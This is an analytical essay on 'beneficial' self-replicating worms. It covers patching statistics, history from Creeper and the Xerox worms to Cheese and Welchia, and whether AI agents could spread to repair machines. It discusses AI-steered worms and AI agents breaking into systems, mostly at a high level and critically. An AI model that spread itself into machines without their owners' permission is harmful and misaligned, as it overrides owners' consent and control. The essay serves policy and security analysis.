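# Beneficial self-replicating programs: the case for and against worms and AI agents that spread in order to repair

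## How worms spread and why so many machines stay unpatched

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Most worms have come from people who meant to do damage or make money from it. Since the early 1980s, researchers have also proposed worms that do something useful on the machines they reach, and a few people have released some. Such a worm would usually make repairs by entering a computer through a security hole, closing the hole, and copying itself to other computers that have the same one. Interest in the idea has returned now that AI systems can find such holes, and often fix them, with little human guidance.

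The case for a repairing worm starts from the claim that owners leave a great many machines open to attack long after a repair exists, and that no amount of urging will change this. There is a good deal of recent data on this claim. Understanding the data requires some vocabulary.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, a dental practice keeps its appointment records on a small server. A researcher finds a flaw in the server's file-sharing software that would let a stranger on the internet take control of the server, and tells the vendor privately. The vendor writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. On the day it releases the patch, the vendor also publishes a notice of the flaw under a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public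 catalogue of vulnerabilities. Later, someone develops an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to get into a machine.

The dentist, meanwhile, has not installed the patch. Nobody at the practice reads security notices, the contractor who set up the server has moved away, and the server still works. A patch protects only the computers that have it installed. The announcement has therefore left the practice slightly worse off, because its server still has the flaw and strangers now know the flaw exists.

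Sometimes, though, attackers find and exploit a flaw before the vendor has a patch for it. This is a zero-day attack.

An intruder can break into the dentist's server by hand. A worm does so automatically, then uses the server to reach others. A virus also copies itself, but it attaches to other programs or files and travels when they do. Older writers often use "virus" for worms as well. If the intruder keeps control of the machines, they may form a botnet, a set of hijacked computers that one person or group controls, usually without the owners' knowledge. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so that it can plan and carry out tasks on a computer. Worms have traditionally followed fixed instructions from their designers. Working in an isolated test network, researchers recently built a worm that an AI model steers, and one of them told Scientific American (*Scientists just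 built a powerful AI computer worm*) that it can learn as it goes.

### Why copying grows so fast, and why it stops

Suppose each running copy of a worm, or replica, makes one new copy an hour. One infected machine becomes two after an hour, four after two hours, 1,024 after ten and more than a million after twenty. Each replica copies itself at a constant rate, so each hour's increase is proportional to the number already running, which is what "exponential growth" means. A technician who patches ten machines an hour still patches only ten in the twentieth hour.

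The growth ends because the worm runs out of vulnerable machines to infect. When half of the computers with the flaw carry the worm, half of the attempts that would have succeeded at the start reach a machine that already has a copy. When nine-tenths carry it, nine in ten of those attempts fail. A graph of the number of infected machines over time looks like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top.

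Patching slows a worm by lowering its reproduction number, R, a term borrowed from epidemiology for the average number of new copies each copy makes. The worm's spread grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. Suppose a worm has an R of 3 on a network where nobody has patched. If owners patch two-thirds of the machines, chosen at random, two-thirds of the worm's attempts to copy itself fail and R falls to 1, the point at which growth stalls. The dentist's neglected server is therefore partly other people's problem, because every unpatched machine helps keep R up.

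### How long owners take

Much of the best recent data is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which the American telecommunications company compiles every year from material that security firms, insurers and police forces supply. Its patching study covers only flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The catalogue held 1,526 entries in February 2026, and these are the flaws that organisations have most reason to fix. The first four rows below come from vulnerability scans, which covered more than 13,000 organisations in the latest year. The last row comes from a separate set of more than a billion scan records.

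| Measure, for flaws in the CISA catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that organisations patched on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Share that organisations patched on no machine | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to patch every affected machine | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of such flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share of individual instances still open at day 28 | 27% | 35% |

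In 2025, then, some 58% of cases fell in between: the organisation had patched some of its affected machines and left others.

The billion records came from Qualys, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Each record is one instance of a flaw, so a single flaw on a thousand laptops produces a thousand records. About 9% of the 2025 instances, some 47 million, are in a long tail that owners show no sign of fixing. In each of the four years that Verizon compared, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open after seven days, regardless of what organisations had spent on staff and tools in the meantime. Verizon's analysts wondered whether they had made a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast organisations can do it.

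*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), Qualys's own account of the figures, attributes the problem to volume, and the data do not support blaming laziness. The number of flaw instances in the data rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations hardly changed. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. (Verizon's figure of 43 days seems to be longer because it counts the time until an organisation has patched its last affected machine.) Defenders patched 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaws concerned, 30% more than in 2024, but this was a smaller share of the total, 12.1% against 16.6%.

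Abbasi concludes that people cannot close the gap by working harder and that organisations need automatic repair at machine speed. Qualys sells such products, which is a reason to discount the conclusion somewhat, though Verizon's separate scan figures also support it. The conclusion does not show that repairing worms are needed, because an organisation can patch its own machines automatically without any program that copies itself.

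A count of open instances doesn't show how many machines a hostile worm could take, because one machine may account for dozens of instances and many machines sit behind other defences. Tenable, another security vendor that supplied data, points out in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that a new flaw on an isolated system can matter far less than an old one on a machine facing the internet. Verizon also acknowledges that some partial patching may be deliberate. A hospital may knowingly leave an old flaw in a scanner's control computer because the update would break the scanner. A count of open flaws does not distinguish that computer from the forgotten server in the dentist's back room.

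On the other hand, the sample probably makes patching look better than it is, because the organisations whose scans reach Verizon have at least set up scanning. The dental practice has not, and neither have most households, so home routers and cameras hardly appear in the data. The datasets also do not separate out devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for the first premise. The 43-day delay does not apply to these devices because no patch is coming, so their owners can only replace them, shield them or leave them vulnerable. A repairing worm would have no official patch to install either, and could only change a setting, block a connection or take the device offline.

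Attackers now favour some equipment that its owners scarcely watch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations by its incident-response firm Mandiant, describes espionage groups that deliberately target routers and VPN gateways, which typically do not run the usual monitoring software.

### How soon attackers arrive

Slow patching matters because attackers are often faster. Google Cloud estimates that in 2025 vulnerabilities were first exploited, on average, seven days before a patch was released. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

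A less alarming count comes from *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. It covers 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June 2026. Attackers had used 23.43% of them on or before the day the CVE entry was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. Roughly three in ten first came under known attack more than a year after publication. However, the median gap between publication and known exploitation shrank from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

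The figures of minus seven days and plus eighty days can both be right, because one is a mean and the other a median, and the two firms track different sets of flaws. A batch of zero-days used months before anyone noticed will pull a mean down a long way. For the argument about repairing worms, the share of flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists matters more than either average. A worm that delivers patches could help only with the rest, which are about three-quarters of the total by VulnCheck's count. The owners of machines with those flaws usually had weeks or months to act.

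Attackers also keep using old flaws. They exploited 991 of the CISA entries in the twelve months to February 2026, and Verizon classed nearly half of those as persistent, meaning that sensors detected attacks on about 96% of days. Four-fifths of the persistent group entered the CVE catalogue before 2024. Exploited flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into an organisation. They were the starting point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 20% a year earlier.

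So the first premise holds reasonably well for organisations. Many flaws that attackers are exploiting stay open for months even though fixes exist, and some stay open indefinitely. It is less clear how well the premise holds for homes and abandoned devices, although it would be surprising if they were patched more promptly.

### Why the question is live again

People made similar complaints about patching twenty years ago, when worms were a routine nuisance. The expected harm from leaving machines unpatched has changed since then.

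The most careful estimate of that cost is in Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. They consider only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have done much more damage, but an accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of the two could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. That figure is their judgement about attacks that did not happen, and they ask readers to treat all their numbers as orders of magnitude.

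Individual hackers regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005. Better security then made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti attribute the difficulty to the need for what they call elite exploits, which work without any action by the user, give the attacker high privileges and succeed against widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya used exploits that came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both worms had used them within two months. Microsoft had issued a patch before the leak, so the victims of WannaCry were in much the same position as the dentist.

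To estimate what would happen if AI removed that obstacle, the researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, with between 17 and 21 people in each round. Respondents compared a world with no further AI progress to one in which frontier AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, respondents assumed that the AI models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them without the developer's oversight. In the second world, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 was roughly three times as high. Expected damage for the year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

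With so few respondents, the exact multiples deserve little weight. The dates matter more, because the survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, when the leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is far better at writing exploits, came afterwards. The median expert had expected the quarter-of-hackers threshold to be crossed in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now regard both forecasts as conservative. They also asked respondents about giving vetted defenders access to new models four months before open release. Several doubted that four months would be enough, and Qualys's long tail of unpatched instances gives their doubts some support.

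A repairing worm that enters machines without their owners' help faces the same obstacle as a hostile one, because it also needs an exploit that works reliably on a great many machines. Anything that makes hostile worms easier to build also helps people build repairing ones.

AI has also increased the number of patches. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November 2026 that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His colleague Ollie Whitehouse had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", the news site The Record reported. So far, few of the flaws found by AI have led to attacks. Of more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported from its Project Glasswing, VulnCheck could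 trace 126 to published CVE entries and only one to confirmed exploitation. Finding flaws in order to fix them is good, but each fix is another patch for owners to install, and they were falling behind before this increase.

At the start of November, British officials had evidence of this surge in discovery but not yet of a matching surge in exploitation. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) gives the details. Attackers had adopted software that lets AI agents carry out break-ins, much of it written for authorised tests of an organisation's defences, and had paired it with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to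 run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

The NCSC gave no figure for the rise, and it was describing agents that people direct at targets, not worms. It also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Advocates of a repairing worm can take this as confirmation that fixable weaknesses stay unfixed until someone uses them to get in. A sceptic can answer that the remedy already exists and owners only need to apply it. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has separately warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. A repairing worm controlled by an AI agent would be one of those systems.

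## What a beneficial worm is, and the argument for one

A beneficial worm is a self-spreading program meant to help the machines it enters. Writers also call it a white worm, a good worm, a benevolent virus or an anti-worm. They have applied these names to very different programs, including one that drew animations on idle office computers and one that broke into strangers' machines to patch them. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev concluded that supporters and opponents disagreed mainly because they meant different things by "virus".

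- Does the program copy itself, or does someone send it? If each copy makes further copies, their number can grow exponentially, and nobody needs a list of the machines. If a server sends every copy, the operator knows where the copies went and can stop sending them.
- Does it enter by an exploit or by permission? An exploit works on a machine whose owner has never heard of the program. Permission may be a setting, a file that serves as an invitation, or a click.
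- Does it stay on machines its operator owns? A company that breaks its own accounting system bears the loss. A stranger who breaks it does not.
- Does it follow fixed instructions, or reason about each machine? Testers can try out fixed instructions beforehand, while an AI agent may do something different on every machine it reaches.

How a worm gets in, whose machines it runs on and whether it can reason all affect how much justification it needs. Most of the debate is about programs that copy themselves, get in through a security hole and spread to strangers' machines, such as the dentist's neglected server. Earlier writers assumed that the program follows fixed instructions.

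### Programs near the boundary

In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a demonstration program called Creeper for the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. Creeper would start printing a file on one computer, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, move there with its files and start running again. It ran on one machine at a time and did not multiply, so it was not yet a worm. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as well. A companion program, Reaper, travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

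Shoch and Hupp (1982) compiled this history in *The "Worm" Programs* with help from people in the Arpanet community, and warned that it was probably not fully accurate. They describe Reaper as moving through the network and do not mention it copying itself. Reaper is an ancestor of the repairing worm because it travelled to clean up other machines, but it removed a harmless experiment and did not fix a flaw.

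Shoch and Hupp's own programs copied themselves without breaking into anything. Their employer, the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), had more than a hundred Alto computers on a local network. Many sat idle at night, running a memory test. Shoch and Hupp wanted to treat the whole building as one computer with a hundred processors. A running copy, which they called a segment, sent a message to one machine after another to find out whether it was free. If the memory test was running, it replied that the machine was free. The segment then asked the machine to restart and load the program from the segment over the network. The Alto's design gave programs on the network no way to seize a machine that was already running something, so a segment could spread only to machines that accepted its request.

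The experiment also depended on the goodwill of the people whose machines it used. Some left disks in their idle computers, and writing to one would have been "a profoundly antisocial act", so Shoch and Hupp left out the code needed to operate a disk. Anyone who wanted a machine back could restart it.

One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another made wake-up calls by telephone and kept the list of calls on several machines, so that a single failure would not stop them. A controlling computer used worms to gather machines that drew successive frames of an animation in parallel. The most practical use was a network test, in which a worm loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines. The machines then exchanged data with one another to show which pairs had unreliable connections. Starting the test by hand on every machine would have been very tedious.

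One of the Xerox worms ran out of control overnight during the early trials, but the work shows that self-copying programs can do useful jobs on machines whose users cooperate. Later writers have sometimes overstated the worms' usefulness. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, credits them with reclaiming file space and delivering mail, but neither is among the five applications that Shoch and Hupp describe.

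An ordinary automatic update is not a worm, because the vendor's server supplies each copy and the updated machine does not pass it on. But Fred Cohen, the computer scientist who first formally defined computer viruses, told Newsweek in *Is There a Case for Viruses* (1995) that much of the new technology for updating networks was "actually virus technology".

Bontchev describes a system that might count as a beneficial worm. A company wants all of its thousands of PCs to run the latest virus scanner. Software on the server checks each PC as it logs in and, if the scanner is out of date, offers to copy over the new version. Users who refuse cannot use the network. Bontchev counts this as a beneficial virus by Cohen's definition, since the package copies parts of itself to other computers. However, he would leave the copying code out of the workstations' version when they do not need it. A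 workstation's copy then makes no further copies, so its R is zero, and updates reach PCs only as fast as people log in. The package spreads like a worm only if it also copies itself from server to server.

Some designs combine real self-copying with permission. Spafford mentions "liveware", Harold Thimbleby's name for software that carries information or updates from machine to machine. It announces itself on arrival and asks the user before doing anything. In 1994 Spafford knew of nobody outside Thimbleby's group who had developed it.

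Hewlett-Packard used worm-like techniques on its own network in a system called Active Countermeasures. According to Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, this was a more conventional scanning system, a forerunner of software that checks a machine's condition before letting it onto a network, although reports at the time said the company had launched a good worm. A scanner looks for vulnerable machines much as a worm does, but it doesn't leave copies of itself on them to continue the search. A company that can reach every machine on its own network has little reason to use a worm.

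### Fred Cohen's case

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), first presented in 1984, introduced the virus as a major security problem, but its definition does not require a virus to do harm. Cohen sees copying as a mechanism and thinks what matters is how people use it. Bontchev agrees with him up to this point, and calls viruses an ethically neutral technology that people have so far used mostly for bad purposes.

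Cohen's earliest example of a good use, proposed in the same work, was the compression virus. It finds a program on the disk, compresses it to save space and attaches itself. When someone runs the program, the attached code first decompresses it. According to Moorer's *The Case for Beneficial Computer Viruses and Worms*, an undergraduate paper from Mississippi State University that defends Cohen, he tested such a virus successfully. Others later wrote a version for ordinary PCs. Bontchev objects that some programs stop working once compressed, and that a single compression tool, or a file system that compresses everything, saves the space without putting a copy of the virus in every file.

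In 1991 Cohen made a more careful proposal for a maintenance virus that would copy itself around a network and do chores that administrators otherwise do by hand, such as deleting old files and checking for errors. It would run only on machines where the administrator had put a particular file as an invitation. Each copy would record how much work it had done, and a built-in rule would terminate copies that did too little, which was meant to keep the population at a useful size. According to Bontchev, this design deals with several of the usual complaints, because an administrator can check beforehand whether the program suits the machine and can shut it down by removing the file.

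Bontchev had two main criticisms. The first was that the program identified an invitation only by the file's name, with no cryptographic check, and that Cohen had written his examples as simple scripts that an attacker could easily alter. The second was that most computers already ran a scheduled program to delete temporary files, so sending copies around the network to do it added work and gained nothing. In a 1999 interview with Moorer, Cohen replied that his maintenance viruses had used few system resources and saved a great deal of human effort. This is a fair answer to the objection that the copies added work, but a weaker one to the objection that they gained nothing, because the effort was saved by automating the chore, which a scheduled program also does.

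Cohen's larger hope was for programs that would outlive any particular computer. Most computers are idle most of the time, and he imagined programs that would find this spare capacity and copy themselves into it to work on very large problems, as IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes. Dibbell's *Viruses Are Good for You* (1995) presented a similar hope to readers of Wired. Cohen also offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, and *Are There Good Viruses?*, an undated web article, says that he had not yet paid it. An unclaimed prize of that size proves little, but if his definition is broad enough to cover update systems already in use, it is odd that none of them won.

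The reaction from other specialists was mostly hostile. Spafford reports that most people in the field considered "good virus" a contradiction in terms, and he blames part of the confusion on a definition so broad that it includes compilers and text editors. According to *Worms and Leeches* (2008), published on security company ESET's WeLiveSecurity site, the anti-malware community generally reacts to the idea with distaste. Cohen said in *Interview with Fred Cohen* that colleagues had blackballed him for refusing to renounce the idea. He tried the name "living programs" in a 1994 book, which added software distribution and distributed databases to the list of uses. He was still defending maintenance viruses in 2014, when he spoke to USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the university where he had begun the work.

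Cohen is right that copying is not harmful in itself, and the Xerox worms are good evidence for this. But this shows only that a useful worm is possible. Cohen's maintenance virus spreads where an administrator has allowed it to, and deletes files that the administrator would have deleted anyway. A program that breaks into a dentist's server to repair it needs much more justification.

### Five premises

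The argument for a repairing worm depends on five claims.

- Need: many machines stay open to attack although a remedy exists, and ordinary updating will not reach them in time.
- Speed: a program that copies itself reaches those machines sooner than an ordinary update would, and soon enough to forestall attackers.
- Safe repair: the program can close the hole on a machine it has never met without breaking something the owner depends on.
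- Control: the people who release it can limit where it goes, correct its mistakes and stop it.
- Permission: they are entitled to change the machines, either because the owners have agreed or because something else justifies acting without agreement.

The reason to use a worm is that machines need a repair and a worm can deliver it faster than ordinary updates. If ordinary updates reach the same machines as quickly, self-copying adds risk without any benefit. An abandoned machine will never get an ordinary update, so even a slow worm would be faster. Whether the worm does more good than harm depends on whether it repairs machines safely and stays under control. Permission is a separate matter, because a worm that repairs a server perfectly has still entered it without the owner's consent.

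The evidence on patching, including the millions of unpatched machines, bears only on the premise about need. The conclusion that a worm should patch those machines also depends on the other four premises.

Moorer defends the "anti-virus virus" with a demonstration that assumes part of what it needs to show. He suggests that researchers keep a second virus ready to hunt down any experimental virus that escapes their laboratory. To test the idea, he simulated ten people sharing programs at random. After 25 rounds, eight had the hostile virus. He then added an eleventh person who carried the cure and ran 75 more rounds, in which the cure spread and drove out the hostile virus.

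The rules of the simulation made this the likely outcome. The cure always removes the hostile virus, the hostile virus can never displace the cure, and the cure never damages a machine. With enough sharing, everyone must end up with the cure. Moorer did include a date on which the cure deletes itself, as a limited form of control, but in his model the deletion always works. The simulation shows what happens if repair is safe and control works, but it doesn't address the difficult question of whether those assumptions hold.

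### Bontchev's twelve objections

About a year before his paper, Bontchev asked the members of Virus-L, an online forum about viruses, for every reason they could think of why a beneficial virus was a bad idea. He sorted their answers into twelve objections, each to one of the five premises. Some lose their force if the owner has agreed to let the program in.

| Objection | Premise it attacks | If the owner has agreed |
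|---|---|---|
| Lack of control: its author cannot predict which machines it will reach | Control | Weaker |
| Recognition: anti-virus software cannot tell it from a hostile virus | Safe repair | Weaker |
| Wasted resources: the copies use disk space, memory and processor time | Safe repair | Weaker |
| Bug containment: its author cannot easily correct or recall every copy | Control | Stands |
| Compatibility: it may stop other programs from working | Safe repair | Weaker |
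| Effectiveness: a program that does not copy itself could do the same job | Speed | Stands |
| Unauthorised modification: it changes other people's data | Permission | Falls |
| Copyright and ownership: changing a program may end the maker's support for it | Permission | Stands |
| Misuse: an attacker could alter it to carry harmful code | Control | Weaker |
| Responsibility: it gives reckless virus writers an excuse | Permission | Stands |
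| Trust: owners lose the sense that they control their machines | Permission | Falls |
| Bad name: people will refuse anything called a virus | Permission | Falls |

Bontchev assumed that all twelve objections mattered because users had raised them, without asking whether they were good ones, and he saw the last two as misunderstandings to work around. His list is therefore an uneven record of what put people off in the early 1990s. None of the objections was that beneficial viruses were unnecessary. People were then proposing viruses that compressed files, encrypted disks, removed other viruses or tidied up, and nobody was yet pointing to the many machines that their owners would never patch.

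Consent removes three objections. An owner who has invited the program in has authorised the change, has kept control of the machine and is evidently not put off by the name. Consent also weakens several other objections, because an owner who knows what is coming can read the specification, accept the extra load and set the anti-virus software to expect the program. Without that warning, Bontchev says, people spend as much time and effort looking for an intruder after a false alarm as they would after a real infection.

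Bontchev's remedy for misuse is a digital signature, which proves cryptographically who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature protects only a machine that checks it. A machine doesn't check code that enters through a security hole, so signatures have to be combined with a requirement for permission.

The owner's consent does not fix a fault that the author discovers after release, and it does not bind third parties. Bontchev's centre once helped a lawyer with poor sight who used screen-enlarging software to read documents. A virus that did little damage had infected his computer, and the software's maker refused him any support until he had removed it and reinstalled from clean originals. The maker would presumably have done the same if the lawyer had consented to the virus.

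Asking permission on arrival can also be dangerous. Bontchev imagines a virus that halts an urgent program on a hospital computer until somebody answers its request. If no one is at the keyboard, the patient who depends on that program could die. He concludes that the virus should never interrupt anyone, and should not enter a computer unless the owner has requested it.

He also argues that a beneficial virus should be a self-contained worm that leaves other programs alone, which removes many of the complaints about compatibility and copyright. This works for a worm that draws animations, but a repairing worm has to alter the flawed software, its settings, or what can connect to it, so those complaints apply to it.

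### Schneier's objection to any payload

The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects all beneficial worms in *Benevolent Worms* (2005), which repeats an essay from 2003. He argues that viral spreading is "inherently bad" whatever the payload, because the requirements of a successful worm conflict with those of good software distribution. Good distribution lets people choose options, adapts the installation to each machine, makes it easy to stop or uninstall, and keeps track of what is installed where. A successful worm is small, runs without the user's consent and keeps going until something stops it. Offering users choices slows the worm down, and changes that help it spread make it a worse way to deliver software.

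He also says that every administrator who distributes software automatically on an office network has wrecked hundreds of machines at the press of a button, even though they could debug and shut down the systems they were using. In a 2008 post also called *Benevolent Worms*, he repeated his explanation that the idea keeps coming back because getting people to install patches takes negotiation and pleading, and a worm turns that into an enjoyable technical problem by forcing them.

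The conflict Schneier describes is real and counts heavily against any worm that has to outrun an attacker, but it does not show that viral spreading is always bad. His conclusion covers only worms that run without consent, because that is how he defines a successful worm. The Xerox worms spread by copying themselves, yet a user could remove one by restarting the machine, and Shoch and Hupp had a command that stopped them all. Some ran for weeks. Cohen's invitation file also allows choice and easy removal. Schneier could rightly reply that these worms worked because they had a small, friendly network and no need to hurry, conditions that a worm racing to patch the internet would lack.

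Seltzer's version of the objection is blunter and concerns only permission: "How dare you decide what code other people should be running". It does not apply to a worm that enters a machine only with permission.

### What an invitation costs

Bontchev then designed a virus that would satisfy all his conditions. In his design, a company publishes a beneficial virus in a public repository and announces it with a digital signature. The virus infects no machines by default, so an administrator who wants it posts a signed invitation. The nearest repository sends a copy, which must prove its identity before the machine lets it in. If the administrator agrees, that machine may then send copies to nearby machines whose administrators have also invited the virus.

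Moorer, who wanted beneficial viruses to succeed, wrote that with so many conditions it would be much easier to download the program and run it. Bontchev's safeguards answer most of the objections in his list, but they strengthen the one about effectiveness, because spreading is hardly necessary when a machine's owner asks for the program.

The same safeguards also keep a beneficial worm from reaching the machines that most need repair. An administrator who reads signed announcements and posts signed invitations has probably installed the patch already. The dentist will never post an invitation, so a standing one like Cohen's file would help only if someone had put it on the server before the contractor moved away.

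## Worms released to repair other people's machines

Several people have released repairing worms into strangers' machines without permission. The worms entered through holes that hostile worms were using or had left behind. Most of the people who wrote them hid their names, so most accounts of the results come from the administrators who had to deal with the worms.

The earliest attempts predate the big internet worms. According to Barber's *Cheese Worm*, a 2001 paper written for a security certificate, the Den Zuko virus, discovered in 1988, was apparently meant to find and remove Brain, the first PC virus. Ten years later Max Butler, then an FBI informant, released a worm onto American military and defence networks to wipe out a hostile worm, ADM. ADM got in through a flaw in BIND, the software that many servers use to turn internet names into numerical addresses. Butler's worm downloaded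 a fix and closed the hole, but it also installed a back door, a hidden way in, on every machine it fixed. When Barber wrote, Butler was serving a 12-to-18-month prison sentence.

A machine with a patched hole and a new back door is closed to everyone except the person who broke in. Butler may have wanted to protect the machines, to keep them for himself, or both, and the worm's behaviour fits any of these. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) describes closing the hole as standard procedure for an intruder, because a hijacked machine is valuable and rivals would want it. Patching is therefore weak evidence that a worm's author meant well.

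### Cheese and Code Green

In March 2001 a hostile worm called Lion spread through Linux servers by exploiting another flaw in BIND. It stole passwords, installed tools that hid it, and opened a back door that let anyone on the internet run commands on the server with full administrator rights. Around 14 May administrators began to notice a second worm, Cheese, which came in through Lion's back door and tried to close it.

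*The "cheese" Worm* (2001), a notice from CERT/CC, the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how Cheese removed every entry that opened a command shell from the file listing a server's services, then restarted the program that reads the file. The worm then searched for other servers with the same back door and copied itself to them, and each copy kept searching until somebody stopped it.

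*Cheese Worm* (Lee, 2001), a post to a mailing list about security incidents, includes an explanation that the worm's author left in the code. The worm's author wrote that the program was meant to keep hackers from making a bad situation worse, and that "it was written to try and do some good". Yet the same person gave the running worm the name of an ordinary web server and changed the dates on its files to match those of old system files, so an owner checking the machine could easily have missed both the worm and the note.

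Cheese's repair was limited even when it worked. None of the steps CERT/CC lists fixed the flaw in BIND, so Lion could return and reopen the back door. Cheese also did not remove the tools Lion had installed, and Lion had already stolen passwords. CERT/CC advised anyone who found Cheese to check the machine for other signs of intrusion. Kevin Houle, who wrote the notice, called the fix "very simplistic" in Computerworld's *New worm tries to fix infected Linux systems* and said it would work on some machines and fail on others. According to Barber, one reason is that some administrators had replaced the program Cheese reconfigured with a more secure one, which kept its settings in a different kind of file.

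The worm's author had also been careless about which machines and settings it would alter. Cheese sent its commands to any computer that accepted a connection on the right port, whether or not Lion had infected it. It removed every entry that mentioned the shell, including any the owner had added on purpose. How often this broke something is unknown. Houle described the worm as relatively harmless in itself, but said in The Register's *'Friendly' Cheese worm reveals many compromised boxes* that it would be very easy to turn it into a destructive one.

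Administrators mostly noticed the scanning. One reported that his firewall logs "went insane" overnight. Another posted records showing that three machines had probed the same three addresses on his network within six hours, presumably looking for Lion's back door. This was a nuisance, but Barber mentions that a few infected machines on one network might do worse and scan hard enough to overload it. Houle concluded from the rise in scanning that a good many servers had been hijacked without their owners' knowledge, because a machine could run Cheese only if it already had an open back door. That supports the premise that repairs were needed, although nobody used the scanning to count the hijacked servers.

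Code Green, from later in the same year, often appears in lists of beneficial worms, but it may never have run in the wild. It targeted Code Red, a worm that had infected Microsoft web servers that summer. On 1 September 2001, someone using the name Herbert HexXer posted Code Green's source code to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. According to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching*, readers could assemble and use it. HexXer disclaimed responsibility for any damage and told people to understand the code before starting "to play with it". Another programmer, Markus Kern, published a similar program called CRclean, but deliberately broke it first so that nobody could release it as published.

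LinuxSecurity introduces these two programs by saying that worms which patch software are "already happening", but publishing a worm's code is different from releasing it. Weaver and Ellis make this distinction, listing Code Green as written, and Welchia and a later program called Anti-Santy as released. On 18 September, some administrators blamed Code Green for an enormous surge in traffic. That afternoon bthaler (2001), in *Not CodeGreen*, told users of the intrusion detector Snort that the cause was almost surely Nimda, a new hostile worm. Somebody may have run Code Green privately or on a small scale, but the one apparent sighting of it spreading was a misidentification, so Code Green should not count as a success or a failure.

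Around this time Cyrus Peikari, the chief technology officer of VirusMD, proposed that a governing body, rather than anonymous programmers, release tested worms after each outbreak, much as health authorities distribute vaccines. Barber objected that writing, reviewing and approving such a worm would take so long that the hostile one would already have infected most of the machines it could reach.

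### Welchia

Welchia, which some security firms called Nachi, made a much better repair than Cheese but did far more damage. It appeared in August 2003, a week after Blaster, a hostile worm that exploited a flaw in a Windows networking service. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw the month before. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that Blaster slowed parts of the internet and made computers restart, but that its planned attack on a Microsoft website failed.

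Welchia entered through the same flaw as Blaster. It deleted Blaster if it found it, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Then it looked for more machines. Its author programmed it to remove itself on 1 January 2004 or after 120 days of running, whichever came first. A worm can hardly make a better repair than installing the vendor's official patch, but Microsoft said the installation did not always work.

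The best-documented damage was to the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which the contractor EDS was building for the US Navy and the Marines and which then had nearly 97,000 users. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that the worm had infected thousands of computers and nearly halted web services on 50,000 of the network's computers. E-mail and some shared drives also slowed.

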